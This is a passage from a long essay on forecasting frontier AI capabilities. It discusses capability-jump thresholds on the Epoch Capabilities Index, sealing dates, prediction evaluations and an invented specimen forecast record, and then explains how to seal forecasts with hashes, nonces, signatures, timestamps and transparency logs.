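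Some tests also turn out to be faulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, on reviews of eight AI tests. The reviewers verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to decide on the other four. A forecast should therefore include the test's version number and a rule for what happens if the test's makers correct or withdraw it, the simplest being to void the question.

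If a forecast set a threshold and the model passed it, the answer should be yes, and the question should not be voided because the test has become too easy. Mantell and Stewart also reported that in six months the best models had gone from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. When a test becomes too easy this quickly, it is probably because models improved faster than people expected. A developer that voided such questions would be deleting the forecasts it had got most wrong.

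After these decisions, "much better" might read:

> Will the first version of the model that the company sells solve at least 60% of the 200 problems in version 3 of a named programming test by 31 December 2027, with no web access, one attempt and at most $25 of computing per problem?

The resolution rule then specifies who runs the test, which published figure counts, how to round it, and what happens if nobody has run the test by the deadline.

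Forecasts of unwanted abilities need the same precision. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.2 could help expert teams with biological research, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. They rated no report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the company's next biological threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. Without that number, later readers could not settle a forecast about whether the model would cross the threshold.

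The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, describes a test that would suit a forecast better. Novices attempt a simulation of the central steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much more often those with the model succeed. A forecaster can set a threshold for that difference.

### A capability jump in numbers

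The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests, nearly 40 when Epoch AI introduced it, into one score per model. Its units are arbitrary, so a score is informative only in comparison with another model's. According to Globaia, a site that charts the data, two models anchor the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI found that the record score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature improved by about 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 and scored 174. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called the rise notable and above what the trend before Astra would have predicted, but added that it was only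 one data point.

Was it a capability jump? The last record on Epoch AI's trend line was Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 on 9 June. Five months at 14 points a year add about 6 points, so the trend predicted roughly 168 for 9 November. With *S* as the new score, *T* as the trend's prediction for the release date and *m* as the margin, a model is a jump if

*S* > *T* + *m*

A margin of 5 puts the threshold at 173, and Fable 5.2 passes it by a single point.

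Past scatter is a reasonable guide to the margin. A straight line through the 13 record scores from September 2024 to June 2026 comes within about 2 points of every one of them, so a gap of more than 5 points would be much larger than any in that period. Ordinary scatter could pass for a jump if the margin were 2 points, while a model would need to be about seven months ahead of the trend to count as a jump if the margin were 8.

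The baseline matters as much as the margin. The table below shows four straight-line projections to 9 November 2026. Each line is drawn through record scores from Epoch AI's table, from a different start date to June 2026.

| Baseline | Predicted score | Fable 5.2's lead | Jump at margin 2? | At margin 5? | At margin 8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers' records since March 2023 | 167 | 7 | Yes | Yes | No |
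| All developers' records since September 2024 | 168 | 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| All developers' records since October 2025 | 171 | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's own records since June 2024 | 165 | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The line that starts in October 2025 is steeper, at about 18 points a year, because records had recently been rising faster. Someone who thinks the trend had already changed would use this line and see no jump at a margin of 5. Starting afresh from GPT-6 Astra's 169 also gives no jump. Fable 5.2 is exactly 5 points higher, which does not exceed the margin even if the forecast allows no time for further progress.

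A forecast based on one company's history can differ from one based on the whole industry's. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread that its pseudonymous author has continued since, argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's progress accelerated by a similar factor only in late 2025. A trend line fitted to Anthropic's records since June 2024 mixes slow and fast periods, so it predicts a low score for November 2026.

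Every row of the table is defensible, so someone who already knows the result can choose the row that gives the verdict they prefer. The table could also have many more rows. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of trend line and four ways of selecting the data, or 32 combinations for a single index. Epoch AI had earlier dated the acceleration to April 2024 and described it as a change from about 8 points a year to about 15. After METR published a graph of Anthropic's internal version of the index, dprkay redrew it in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) using only public models, only the Opus family and other selections, and the apparent trend changed with the selection.

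Epoch AI's April 2026 study also contains a good method for choosing a baseline in advance. The researchers fitted each curve to early data, measured its errors in predicting later scores, then added one more data point and repeated the process. They had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the following six months. On three of the four measures they studied, the best choice was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A developer could run the same comparison before sealing a forecast and record the best curve, along with the list of models it used.

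Published index scores can also change. Lee reported a score of 166 for Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but Epoch AI had revised it to 169 by November. Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models and tests, and in November it also changed its statistical method, which moved scores by about a point on average. Since Fable 5.2 clears the threshold by only one point, a revision of this size could reverse the result. A careful rule would name the baseline models in advance but take their scores and the new model's score from the first edition of the index that includes the new model, so that the threshold and the new score are on the same scale.

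Measurement error is a separate problem. Epoch AI's 90% range for Claude Fable 5 ran from 159 to 166, which is wider than the margin. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new method, which gives better-justified ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. For instance, Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A developer could use the same approach in its resolution rule and count a jump only if the new model is at least 90% likely to be above the threshold.

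Even an undisputed jump on the index would not show how good a model is at a particular kind of work. In Lee's breakdown, Astra ranked first overall and in mathematics but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard for employees. A forecast about the index covers only a set of tests, so a developer that cares about a particular kind of work should write a separate question about it.

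### Four possible sealing dates

The later a developer seals its forecast, the more its staff already know.

| Sealing date | What staff know | What an accurate forecast would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The plan and results from smaller models | Foresight about the whole project | The plan may change, or the company may drop the model |
| At a checkpoint after pretraining | The model's loss | Understanding of what later training will add | Staff may already have tried the unfinished model |
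| Before the first evaluation | How training went | Understanding of how training results carry over to tests | Outsiders cannot easily tell which test was first |
| Before release | Most of the test results | Little about foresight | Staff know the answers |

The checkpoint between a model's two main training stages is a useful time to fix a forecast. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it learns from rewards for tasks such as solving science problems or writing code. At the checkpoint, staff already know the model's loss, the measure of prediction error that OpenAI forecast for GPT-4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the loss of Anthropic's past models and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

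Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan considered loss a flawed basis for a limit. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of his post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives his three reasons: loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds, a developer can make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, and a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which could make models less safe.

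For forecasting, the first reason matters most. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, 0.904, and o3's was barely lower at 0.902, but on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a forecaster who went by loss alone would have ranked it above o3. Staff who know a model's loss therefore still have much to predict about its capabilities, and a forecast sealed at that point can show how well they understand the second stage of training.

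Forecasts can also be about loss, but the rule for settling them has to be strict. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model trained never to produce the letter "Z" would have an infinitely bad loss. That trick would be obvious, but finding subtler ones would take competent auditors, and in some cases it may be unclear what counts as a trick. They think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of texts for testing every developer's models.

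A forecast sealed just before release is too late for nearly every purpose of sealing forecasts. Suppose staff see their model score 174 in internal tests, then seal a 95% probability that it will beat 173. The forecast comes true and makes the company look more accurate, even though staff already knew the score. Sincerely trying to write down what they expected before the tests doesn't solve the problem, because knowing the score can still influence their answers, as knowing the ending did for Fischhoff's readers in 1975 when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

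A developer can know about a capability jump long before releasing a model that shows it. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model dated September 2026 scored 181.8 on the company's version of the index. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, scored 179.4 on the same scale, and another unreleased model from November scored 186.3. Staff had probably known for weeks before Fable 5.2 came out that Anthropic could build something stronger. These scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's 174, so forecasters must also specify whose index they mean.

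Release is still a sensible time to seal forecasts about what happens afterwards, such as how often users find a way around the safeguards.

### Predicting the next batch of tests

Staff who have already seen some results can still make useful forecasts about the rest. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Chan proposes "prediction evaluations" to test how well a developer understands its model. In Chan's main example, a developer submits a model and its test results to a regulator, which builds a second set of tests with a wider range of inputs. The regulator describes these tests in detail but keeps the developer in a monitored setting where it cannot run them on the model. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed or fail on each test, and the regulator compares the predictions with what the model does.

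The idea is that a developer unable to predict the second batch probably cannot predict how the model will behave with the public either. Chan suggests that accuracy close to 50% on these yes-or-no questions would indicate poor understanding, and that the regulator could respond by asking for more tests or even blocking release. That benchmark works only if the model passes about half the tests. If it passes 90% of them, a developer that always answers "yes" will be right 90% of the time without understanding the model. Chan's other benchmark avoids this problem by comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it.

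Chan raises two doubts about the proposal. A developer worried about untested situations could run more tests instead of making predictions, and everyone may predict so badly that comparing developers is pointless. Finding that everyone predicts badly would still help a company correct for hindsight bias, because it would give people who believe they foresaw the last result evidence that they can't predict such results.

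Penalties could distort the forecasts. Underestimating a dangerous ability may do more harm than overestimating it, but if a regulator punishes underestimates more heavily, developers will learn to predict high. Chan suggests also judging the reasoning behind each prediction and looking for developers that repeatedly overestimate.

### Release dates or a fixed calendar

The duty to file a forecast should not depend on a model's release. Developers already write long reports at that point, so adding a forecast would be convenient, but the results are known by then. There are also broader reasons not to attach new duties to a release. Launches are complicated and companies are in a hurry, so any task that could delay one will tend to be done quickly and badly. A model can also do harm before its release, because the company uses it internally and someone could steal it, yet a duty that begins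 at release suggests that the danger begins there too. A company that kept its strongest model for its own research would never have to file anything about it.

Alternatively, a developer could seal forecasts on a fixed schedule. On the first working day of each quarter, for example, it could seal a forecast covering every model it expects to finish training within six months, whether or not it plans to release them. Launches would not have to wait for the paperwork, and a missing forecast would be easy to notice. A regular series of forecasts would also be more informative than a handful tied to big launches.

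If a developer seals forecasts only on fixed dates, a date might fall just after a decisive test, or the company might start and finish a model between two dates. If AI speeds up research a good deal, more will change between quarterly forecasts. Staff may also start copying last quarter's numbers out of habit. A developer can avoid most of these problems by sealing a forecast every quarter and another before each large training run, and noting in each one which results its staff have already seen.

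### Formulas and staff judgement

Some forecasts come from a formula. OpenAI made its predictions for GPT-4 by extrapolating from smaller models. Apollo Research first predicted a model's rating on Chatbot Arena (a site where users compare models' answers) from its release date, and then predicted its test scores from that rating. Anyone can rerun a formula, so if a developer seals it along with its data, nobody can later claim that it gave a different answer.

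A formula becomes inaccurate when the relationship behind it changes, and in AI such relationships have changed quickly. An analysis by METR, described by 机器之心, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a matching acceleration in scores on the capabilities index. A formula that converted loss into index points using 2025 data would therefore have predicted scores that were too high. In 2024 the predictions would have been too low, because reinforcement learning raised scores while loss stayed flat.

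Staff can account for changes that a formula misses, because they know whether the company plans a new kind of training and whether the last model disappointed its makers. They also have reasons to be hopeful, and a manager's view can influence everyone in the room. There seems to be no published comparison of the two methods on the same unreleased models, but a developer can find out which to trust by sealing forecasts from both. Adding Chan's control group as a third forecast would show whether inside knowledge helps.

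### Collecting the probabilities

Each forecaster should write down a probability alone, before any meeting about the question. Otherwise the first number someone says aloud can anchor everyone else's. A junior researcher who thinks a jump is 40% likely may also hesitate to say so after the head of research says 5%.

Discussion is still useful, because one person may know something the others don't. Staff can meet after handing in their numbers and then give a second set, as long as the record keeps both. The company should decide beforehand how to combine the answers, for instance by taking the median. It should record each person's number alongside the median, which, like a pooled industry forecast, doesn't show who expected what.

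Each number should come with a sentence or two of reasons and a list of what the forecaster had seen, including plans, loss curves and any test results. Readers can then set aside forecasts from anyone who had already seen part of the answer.

The probabilities also have to be consistent with each other. Someone who gives a model a 30% chance of passing 180 on the index cannot also give it a 40% chance of passing 185. Checking for inconsistencies before sealing takes a few minutes and catches careless forecasts.

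### A specimen record

The following record is invented. Seven employees of an AI developer complete it on 11 January 2027, before training starts on the company's next model. They have seen the training plan and the results of smaller models. The first four probabilities assume that the company finishes the model, and the fifth is the probability that it doesn't. The deadline for every question is 31 December 2027.

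| Question | How to settle it | Staff range | Staff median | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Will the model be a capability jump, with an ECI score above 179 + 14*t*, where *t* is the number of years from 9 November 2026 to its release or first internal use? | Epoch AI's first published score for the model; void if there is none | 5–40% | 12% | 3% |
| 2. Will it solve at least 60% of version 3 of a named programming test, with one attempt and at most $25 per problem? | An outside tester runs it; void only if the makers withdraw the test | 35–75% | 55% | 48% |
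| 3. Will its pretraining loss be at least 0.01 below that of the company's current best model? | An auditor measures both models on texts it chose before training and kept secret | 50–90% | 70% | 80% |
| 4. Will novices with the model complete a simulated part of a biological attack at a rate at least 20 percentage points above novices without it? | An outside laboratory compares two groups of 50, using the version without misuse safeguards; void if it cannot run the study | 3–25% | 8% | None |
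| 5. Will the company release the model, or use it for its own research? | The company's announcement or its access logs | 70–95% | 88% | None |

The first question starts the trend from Fable 5.2's score of 174 and adds a margin of 5. If the staff had kept the older trend line, a model that only maintained Fable 5.2's lead over that line would have counted as a second jump. If the new model comes out in early May 2027, half a year after Fable 5.2, it will need to score above about 186 to count as a jump.

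Questions 4 and 5 have no formula because the company has no earlier results to extrapolate from. For question 1, the formula gives 3% because past records stayed close to the trend. The forecaster who wrote 5% gives the same reason. The one who wrote 40% notes that Fable 5.2 had just broken that pattern and the plan for the new model includes far more reinforcement learning than the company has tried before.

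## Sealing a forecast with hashes, timestamps and public logs

The invented record of 11 January 2027 is still an ordinary file. In December, anyone with access could change the staff median for a capability jump from 12% to 60%, and the new version would look as genuine as the old one. To make such a change detectable, the company can compute a short code from the record's exact contents and publish the code in January. The code reveals nothing about the forecast, but it will no longer match the file if anyone edits the record.

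The procedure has seven steps, and free software can do most of the work in a few minutes:

1. Save the record as a plain text file and stop editing it.
2. Generate a nonce, which is a long random number.
3. Compute a hash, or short fingerprint, from the nonce and the record together.
4. Sign the hash with the company's digital key.
5. Have an outside service timestamp the signed hash.
6. Publish the hash, the signature and the timestamp.
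7. Store the file and the nonce safely, with copies in more than one place.

To open the forecast a year later, the company publishes the file and the nonce. Anyone can then repeat step 3 and compare the result with the January hash.

### Fixing the exact bytes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a US government standard widely used on the internet, produces 256 bits (ones and zeros), usually written as 64 letters and digits. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Even a tiny edit gives a completely different code, so comparing two hashes shows whether a file has changed, but not where or by how much.

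A hash depends on the file's bytes, the numbers in which a computer stores it, and these can change while the words stay the same. A word processor may record a new date when someone saves a document, and some programs convert the invisible characters at the ends of lines. Either change would produce a different hash and make an honest company appear to have altered its forecast. Plain text lowers this risk, and staff should keep the original file because a retyped or exported copy may differ from it. Before publishing anything, they can also rehearse the unsealing by checking the file against its hash on another computer.

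The seal covers only what is in the file, so the specimen record needs the company's name, the probabilities, the full wording of each question and the rules for settling it. If the formula's forecasts depend on a large data file, staff can hash that file separately and include its hash in the record.

### Binding and hiding

The hash that the company publishes is a commitment, a value that fixes a hidden record without revealing it:

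*c* = *H*(nonce, record)

Here *H* is the hash function and *c* is the commitment. A good commitment is hiding, meaning nobody can work out the record from *c*, and binding, meaning the company cannot produce a different record that gives the same *c*.

A hash without a nonce hides a forecast very badly. Suppose the record is the sentence "We give our next model a 12% chance of being a capability jump." If the probability is a whole number from 0 to 100, anyone who knows the wording can hash all 101 versions of the sentence and see which one matches. Sealing the five staff medians in one file would help little, because a computer that tested ten million combinations a second would get through all 10.5 billion or so (101⁵) in about 18 minutes. Keeping the wording secret isn't a reliable defence either, because a former employee may have kept a draft.

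A nonce of 256 random bits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so anyone trying to guess the forecast would also have to guess the nonce, which is infeasible. Staff need a new nonce for each record because opening one forecast reveals its nonce, which would leave any other forecast that shared it open to guessing.

The nonce should also have a fixed length. If a program joins a variable-length nonce directly to the record, the nonce 77 and the record "12%" give "7712%", but so do the nonce 771 and the record "2%". The company could then open the same commitment as either forecast. If the first 256 bits are always the nonce, the file can be divided in only one way. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to look for flaws in published cryptographic schemes and found that byte encodings without boundaries were a recurring cause of failure. In one commitment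 scheme, a commitment could be opened to any message. These flaws came from how designers had put their schemes together, so a developer has good reason to use the simple formula above instead of inventing its own.

Binding depends on how hard it is to find two files with the same hash. *Colliding the sum checksum* (McPherrin, 2019) describes a course in which students handed in a checksum of their programming homework on paper, so that nobody could change the code after the deadline. The checksum had only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values, so a cheating student could have kept making small changes to an improved program until its checksum matched the one on paper.

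A dishonest AI developer would have an easier task than that student, because it also writes the original record. Before publishing anything, it could prepare many versions of a pessimistic forecast and many of an optimistic one, then look for one of each with the same hash, which cryptographers call a collision. With a 16-bit code, about 300 files give an even chance that two collide. With SHA-256, the search takes roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about ten billion years on equipment that computes a billion trillion hashes a second.

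### What a signature adds

A digital signature shows that someone with a particular secret key approved a piece of data. The company signs the commitment with its secret key, and outsiders check the signature with the matching public key. The company then cannot easily claim that an outsider made an embarrassing forecast.

A signature does not show that the signer read the record, since a person can sign a hash without seeing the file. A rival could also copy the commitment from the company's website, sign it, and claim the forecast as its own once the company reveals it. The company can guard against this by including its name in the record before hashing it.

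The order of signing and timestamping matters because keys expire and are sometimes stolen. A timestamp that covers the signature shows that the signature existed while the key was still good. *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001), the internet standard also known as RFC 3161, includes an example of this use.

### Four ways to prove the date

RFC 3161 sets out the simplest way to prove a date. The company sends the hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs both and returns the result as a token. The authority never sees the forecast. RFC 3161 calls the authority a "Trusted Third Party", and the proof depends on that trust. If the authority conspired with the company, or someone stole its key, they could create a token in December and date it January.

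Haber and Stornetta, in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, proposed a remedy in 1991, when both worked at the research company Bellcore. They wanted to make false dates infeasible even if the timestamping service colluded with its customer. In a linked scheme, the service computes each new entry partly from the one before:

*L*ₙ = *H*(*L*ₙ₋₁, *c*ₙ)

where *c*ₙ is the newest customer's hash and *L*ₙ is the new link. To slip in a backdated forecast, the service would have to change every later link, and customers with later certificates could notice. A newspaper makes this harder still. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the *New York Times*. Surety cannot alter the copies in libraries, so each printed hash fixes every link before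 it. But somebody has to be able to find that hash years later. Haber and Stornetta, in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, note that the scheme's security depends on "the reliable availability of certain hash values".

OpenTimestamps records hashes in the Bitcoin ledger instead of a newspaper. Thousands of computers hold copies of this ledger, and rewriting an old part would require redoing an enormous amount of computation. OpenTimestamps combines many users' hashes into one and puts that in a single Bitcoin transaction, so its creator, Peter Todd, could offer the service free. Todd also promised a usable timestamp in about a second, before Bitcoin confirms the transaction. Until that confirmation, the user depends on the server that collects the hashes. The times in the ledger can be off by an hour or two, which hardly matters for a forecast made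 months ahead.

The fourth option is a transparency log, a public list where an operator can add entries but nobody can change or remove old ones without being detected. The operator gives the company a receipt showing that the company's commitment is in the list.

| Method | Whom readers must trust | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamping authority | The authority and the security of its key | The authority or a thief issues a token with a false date |
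| Linked timestamps | Whoever holds independent copies of the published hashes | No copy survives, or the service rewrites the links since the last published hash |
| Bitcoin through OpenTimestamps | No single organisation, but the ledger as a whole | Someone rewrites the ledger, or the company loses the file that connects its hash to the transaction |
| Transparency log | The operator, unless independent witnesses check the log | The operator delays or backdates entries, or shows different lists to different readers |

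A developer can use several of these methods at once. Getting both a timestamping token and a Bitcoin timestamp for the same commitment costs almost nothing, and a forger would have to defeat both.

### How a log proves that it contains a record

A log may hold millions of entries, and a reader who wants to check one forecast shouldn't have to download them all. Logs avoid this by arranging hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash above the bottom row is computed from the two below it. With eight records, the tree looks like this:

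```
                  root
               /        \
            E              F
          /   \          /   \
        A       B      C       D
       / \     / \    / \     / \
      h1 h2   h3 h4  h5 h6   h7 h8
```

The bottom row contains the hashes of the eight records. *A* is the hash of h1 and h2 together, *E* is the hash of *A* and *B*, and the root is the hash of *E* and *F*. A change to any record changes every hash on the path above it, including the root.

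Suppose the company's commitment is the third record. To prove that it is in the tree, the operator supplies three hashes: h4, *A* and *F*. The reader then

- hashes the commitment to get h3
- hashes h3 and h4 to get *B*
- hashes *A* and *B* to get *E*
- hashes *E* and *F* to get the root.

If the result equals the root the operator published, the record is in the tree. The operator cannot invent three hashes that make a missing record produce that root, because that would require the same kind of search as forging a commitment. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof needs about 20 hashes for a log of a million records and about 30 for a billion.

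The operator must also be able to prove that it has only added records to the log. Suppose a reader saved the root *E* when the log had four records, and it now has eight. The operator supplies *F*, the root of the four new records, and the reader checks that hashing *E* and *F* together gives the new root. If someone had altered the third record in the meantime, the first four records would no longer produce *E*, and the check would fail.

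The check takes a little more work when the old log is not exactly half the size of the new one. If the old log had six records, its root was the hash of *E* and *C*. The operator supplies *E*, *C* and *D*. The reader combines *E* and *C* to confirm the old root, then uses *D* to build *F* and the new root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling give the general algorithm in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* and show that these proofs also stay short as a log grows.

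Some logs first return only a signed promise to add a record within a set time. A developer should wait for the proof of inclusion and store it with the file. If the operator can't produce that proof by the deadline, the signed promise is evidence that the operator broke its commitment.

### Logs that show different histories

These proofs don't stop a dishonest operator from maintaining two trees and showing them to different people. For example, the third record might commit the company to a 12% forecast in the tree shown to a regulator in January, and to a 60% forecast in the tree shown to journalists in December. Each tree passes every test on its own, and each can have a proper history of growth. Cryptographers call this a split view or equivocation.

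The regulator and the journalists would discover the fraud if they compared roots, because two different trees of the same size have different roots. Laurie and colleagues call this comparison "gossip". They left its design to others and advised treating each log as a trusted third party in the meantime. The Austrian security centre A-SIT points out that gossip works only if many people take part, and that the alternative is to depend on outside auditors. Few people are likely to compare roots regularly to check AI forecasts.

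A witness is an independent organisation that compares a log's roots on behalf of readers. It keeps the last root it saw. When the operator publishes a new one, the witness asks for proof that the operator has only added entries since then, and signs the new root if the proof is valid. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. The specification *tlog cosignature* defines a standard format for these signatures, in which each witness also signs the time, and this limits backdating by the operator.

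This gives more protection when readers require more signatures. If readers require signatures from *q* of *n* witnesses, an operator with two histories needs *q* signatures on each, so at least 2*q* − *n* witnesses would have to sign both. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, one corrupt witness could be enough. With a threshold of four, at least three would have to cheat, but the log would be unusable whenever two witnesses were offline.

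Universities, regulators and rival developers could act as witnesses for a log of AI forecasts. Witnesses check only how the log has grown, so they would not need to see any forecast, and their signatures would not be evidence that a forecast is honest or sensible.

### The logs that exist now

Certificate Transparency is the best-known system of this kind. Websites use certificates to prove their identity to browsers, and public logs of these certificates let a site's owner spot one that was issued to an impostor. Version 2.0, by Laurie and colleagues, has only Experimental status at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. The discussion *reference code for validating Merkle consistency proofs* (June 2025), on the project's mailing list, pointed to working software for logs of the original design and for a newer "static" design. These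 logs accept only certificates, so a developer can't simply put a forecast in them, but the same method would work for any kind of data.

The IETF has since produced a more general design called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and was published in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first formal stage of an internet standard. The design is for software companies that need a lasting record of statements such as security reports, but the format can hold other statements. A company signs a statement, a log operator checks the signature and adds the statement to the log, and the company gets a receipt that anyone can check offline. One example receipt comes from a tree of eight entries and contains three hashes, as in the tree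 above.

SCITT suits sealed forecasts because a company can register the hash of a sensitive document without submitting the document. But not all the supporting standards are finished. *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which describes how different companies' software should communicate with a log, was still a draft in May 2026.

SCITT requires logs to show everyone the same history, but lets each operator choose how. In a 2026 proposal that is not an IETF standard, Fassbender argues that an operator could still delay or backdate entries because the log has no outside reference point. The proposal would add one by anchoring entries in Bitcoin through OpenTimestamps.

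Sigsum is a smaller and stricter design. It logs signed checksums, which is all a sealed forecast needs, and has witnesses built in. It supports only one hash function, SHA-256, and one signature method, which keeps the software simple but makes either one harder to replace later.

Anyone reading a public log can see when a company made an entry, even if the contents stay hidden. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone could compare records to work out the order in which a company built and signed its products. An AI developer that sealed a forecast before every large training run would reveal its training schedule to competitors. Also sealing forecasts on fixed dates would make the schedule harder to infer, and the company could delay publishing the commitments it made between those dates if a timestamping authority or another outside party had already dated them.

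### What a timestamp leaves open

All of these methods make a record tamper-evident, but none prevents tampering. Staff can still edit the file, but the edited version won't match the hash. FOSDEM's *Sigsum detecting rogue signatures through transparency* (2025), a recorded conference talk, makes the same distinction for software updates. A log cannot stop an attacker who has stolen a company's signing key from sending out a malicious update, but it can help people find out. A commitment gives no protection unless someone checks it at the opening.

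A timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain date, but not that anyone believed the forecast. A manager could have made up all seven probabilities, or the staff could have agreed on a number that would look good later. If each forecaster signs their answer with their own key, the record shows who signed which number, though still not whether they believed it. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar limit in SCITT, where registration shows who made a statement but not whether it is true.

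A timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain date, but the record could be much older. Staff could seal October's forecasts in January and present them as new, hiding that they had ignored three months of evidence. To show that a file is recent, they can include something nobody could have predicted, such as the hash of the latest Bitcoin block. This proves that somebody assembled the file after that block appeared, but the forecasts inside it could still be old.

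As with OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4, outsiders would also need other evidence, such as computing logs, to check what the forecasters could already have seen.

A timestamp cannot prove that a forecast is the only one a company sealed, so the company could seal many contradictory forecasts and reveal only the one that came true.

### Lost nonces and ageing algorithms

If the company loses the nonce, nobody can check the forecast against the commitment, even if the company still has the genuine file. Searching through 10⁷⁷ possible nonces is infeasible for the company as well as for outsiders. The simplest precaution is to put the nonce on the first line of the record, so that there is only one file to keep, and to store copies with more than one custodian. Leaking the nonce is less harmful than losing it, because outsiders could then test guesses about the forecast, but the company still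 couldn't replace the forecast with a different one that matches the commitment.

Algorithms age more slowly, but they can fail, as the older hash function SHA-1 has. *Solving for faster SHA-1 collision detection* (Reis, 2026) explains that attackers can now make "chosen-prefix" collisions in SHA-1, in which they pick two different beginnings and compute endings that give both files the same hash. A dishonest forecaster could use this method to give a 12% forecast and a 60% forecast the same hash. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to software, still commonly uses SHA-1, although programs can detect collisions made in this way. Git also accepts whatever date the user's computer supplies. A developer that keeps its forecasts in Git should therefore seal them separately.

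SHA-256 is much more secure, but attacks on weakened versions of it advanced in 2026. The function scrambles each block of data in 64 steps, and researchers test its strength by attacking versions with fewer steps. For more than a decade, collision attacks reached no more than 31 steps. *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended them to 37. Other researchers produced a collision for 36 steps and designed an attack on 38. In November, Porechna, Benisek and colleagues (2026) described an attack on 39 steps in *Free State Words, Claws and Lists*. It would take the equivalent of about 2⁹⁸·⁷ runs of the shortened function. They have not carried it out in full, and they write that the full function keeps "a substantial security margin".

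Working backwards from a hash to an input is harder still. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) covers the versions that researchers can reverse in practice, which have less than a third of the full 64 steps. Theoretical attacks reach 45 steps. None of these results lets anyone swap or read a forecast sealed with the full SHA-256. But progress from 31 steps to 39 within a year is fast, and a company that wants its records to last for decades should plan to replace the function eventually.

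AI could speed up such attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that a Claude model had found a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed signature method designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a shortened version of the cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026) expects established hash functions to survive AI. His first reason is that their designers deliberately remove the tidy mathematical structure that attackers can exploit in signature methods such as HAWK. His second is that researchers have already explored the main type of attack on hash functions very thoroughly. These are good reasons, but Aumasson helped design a hash function, BLAKE3, and his view is still a forecast because nobody has proved that SHA-256 is secure.

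Old seals can survive a later break in their hash function. To exploit collisions, a cheat must prepare both records before publishing the commitment. If SHA-256 collisions become practical in 2040, a forecast that the company sealed in 2027 will still be binding, because replacing it would require finding a second file that matches an existing hash. That is much harder, and it remains impractical even for SHA-1.

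Signatures are more fragile in this respect. Anyone who broke a timestamping authority's key in 2040 could issue tokens dated 2027 that readers could not tell from real ones. To prevent this, the company can renew its timestamps before the old method becomes unsafe. It uses a newer function to hash the record and its original timestamp together, then has the result timestamped again. Similarly, Laurie and colleagues' design requires log operators to freeze a log if its hash function becomes unsafe, and recommends starting a new one.

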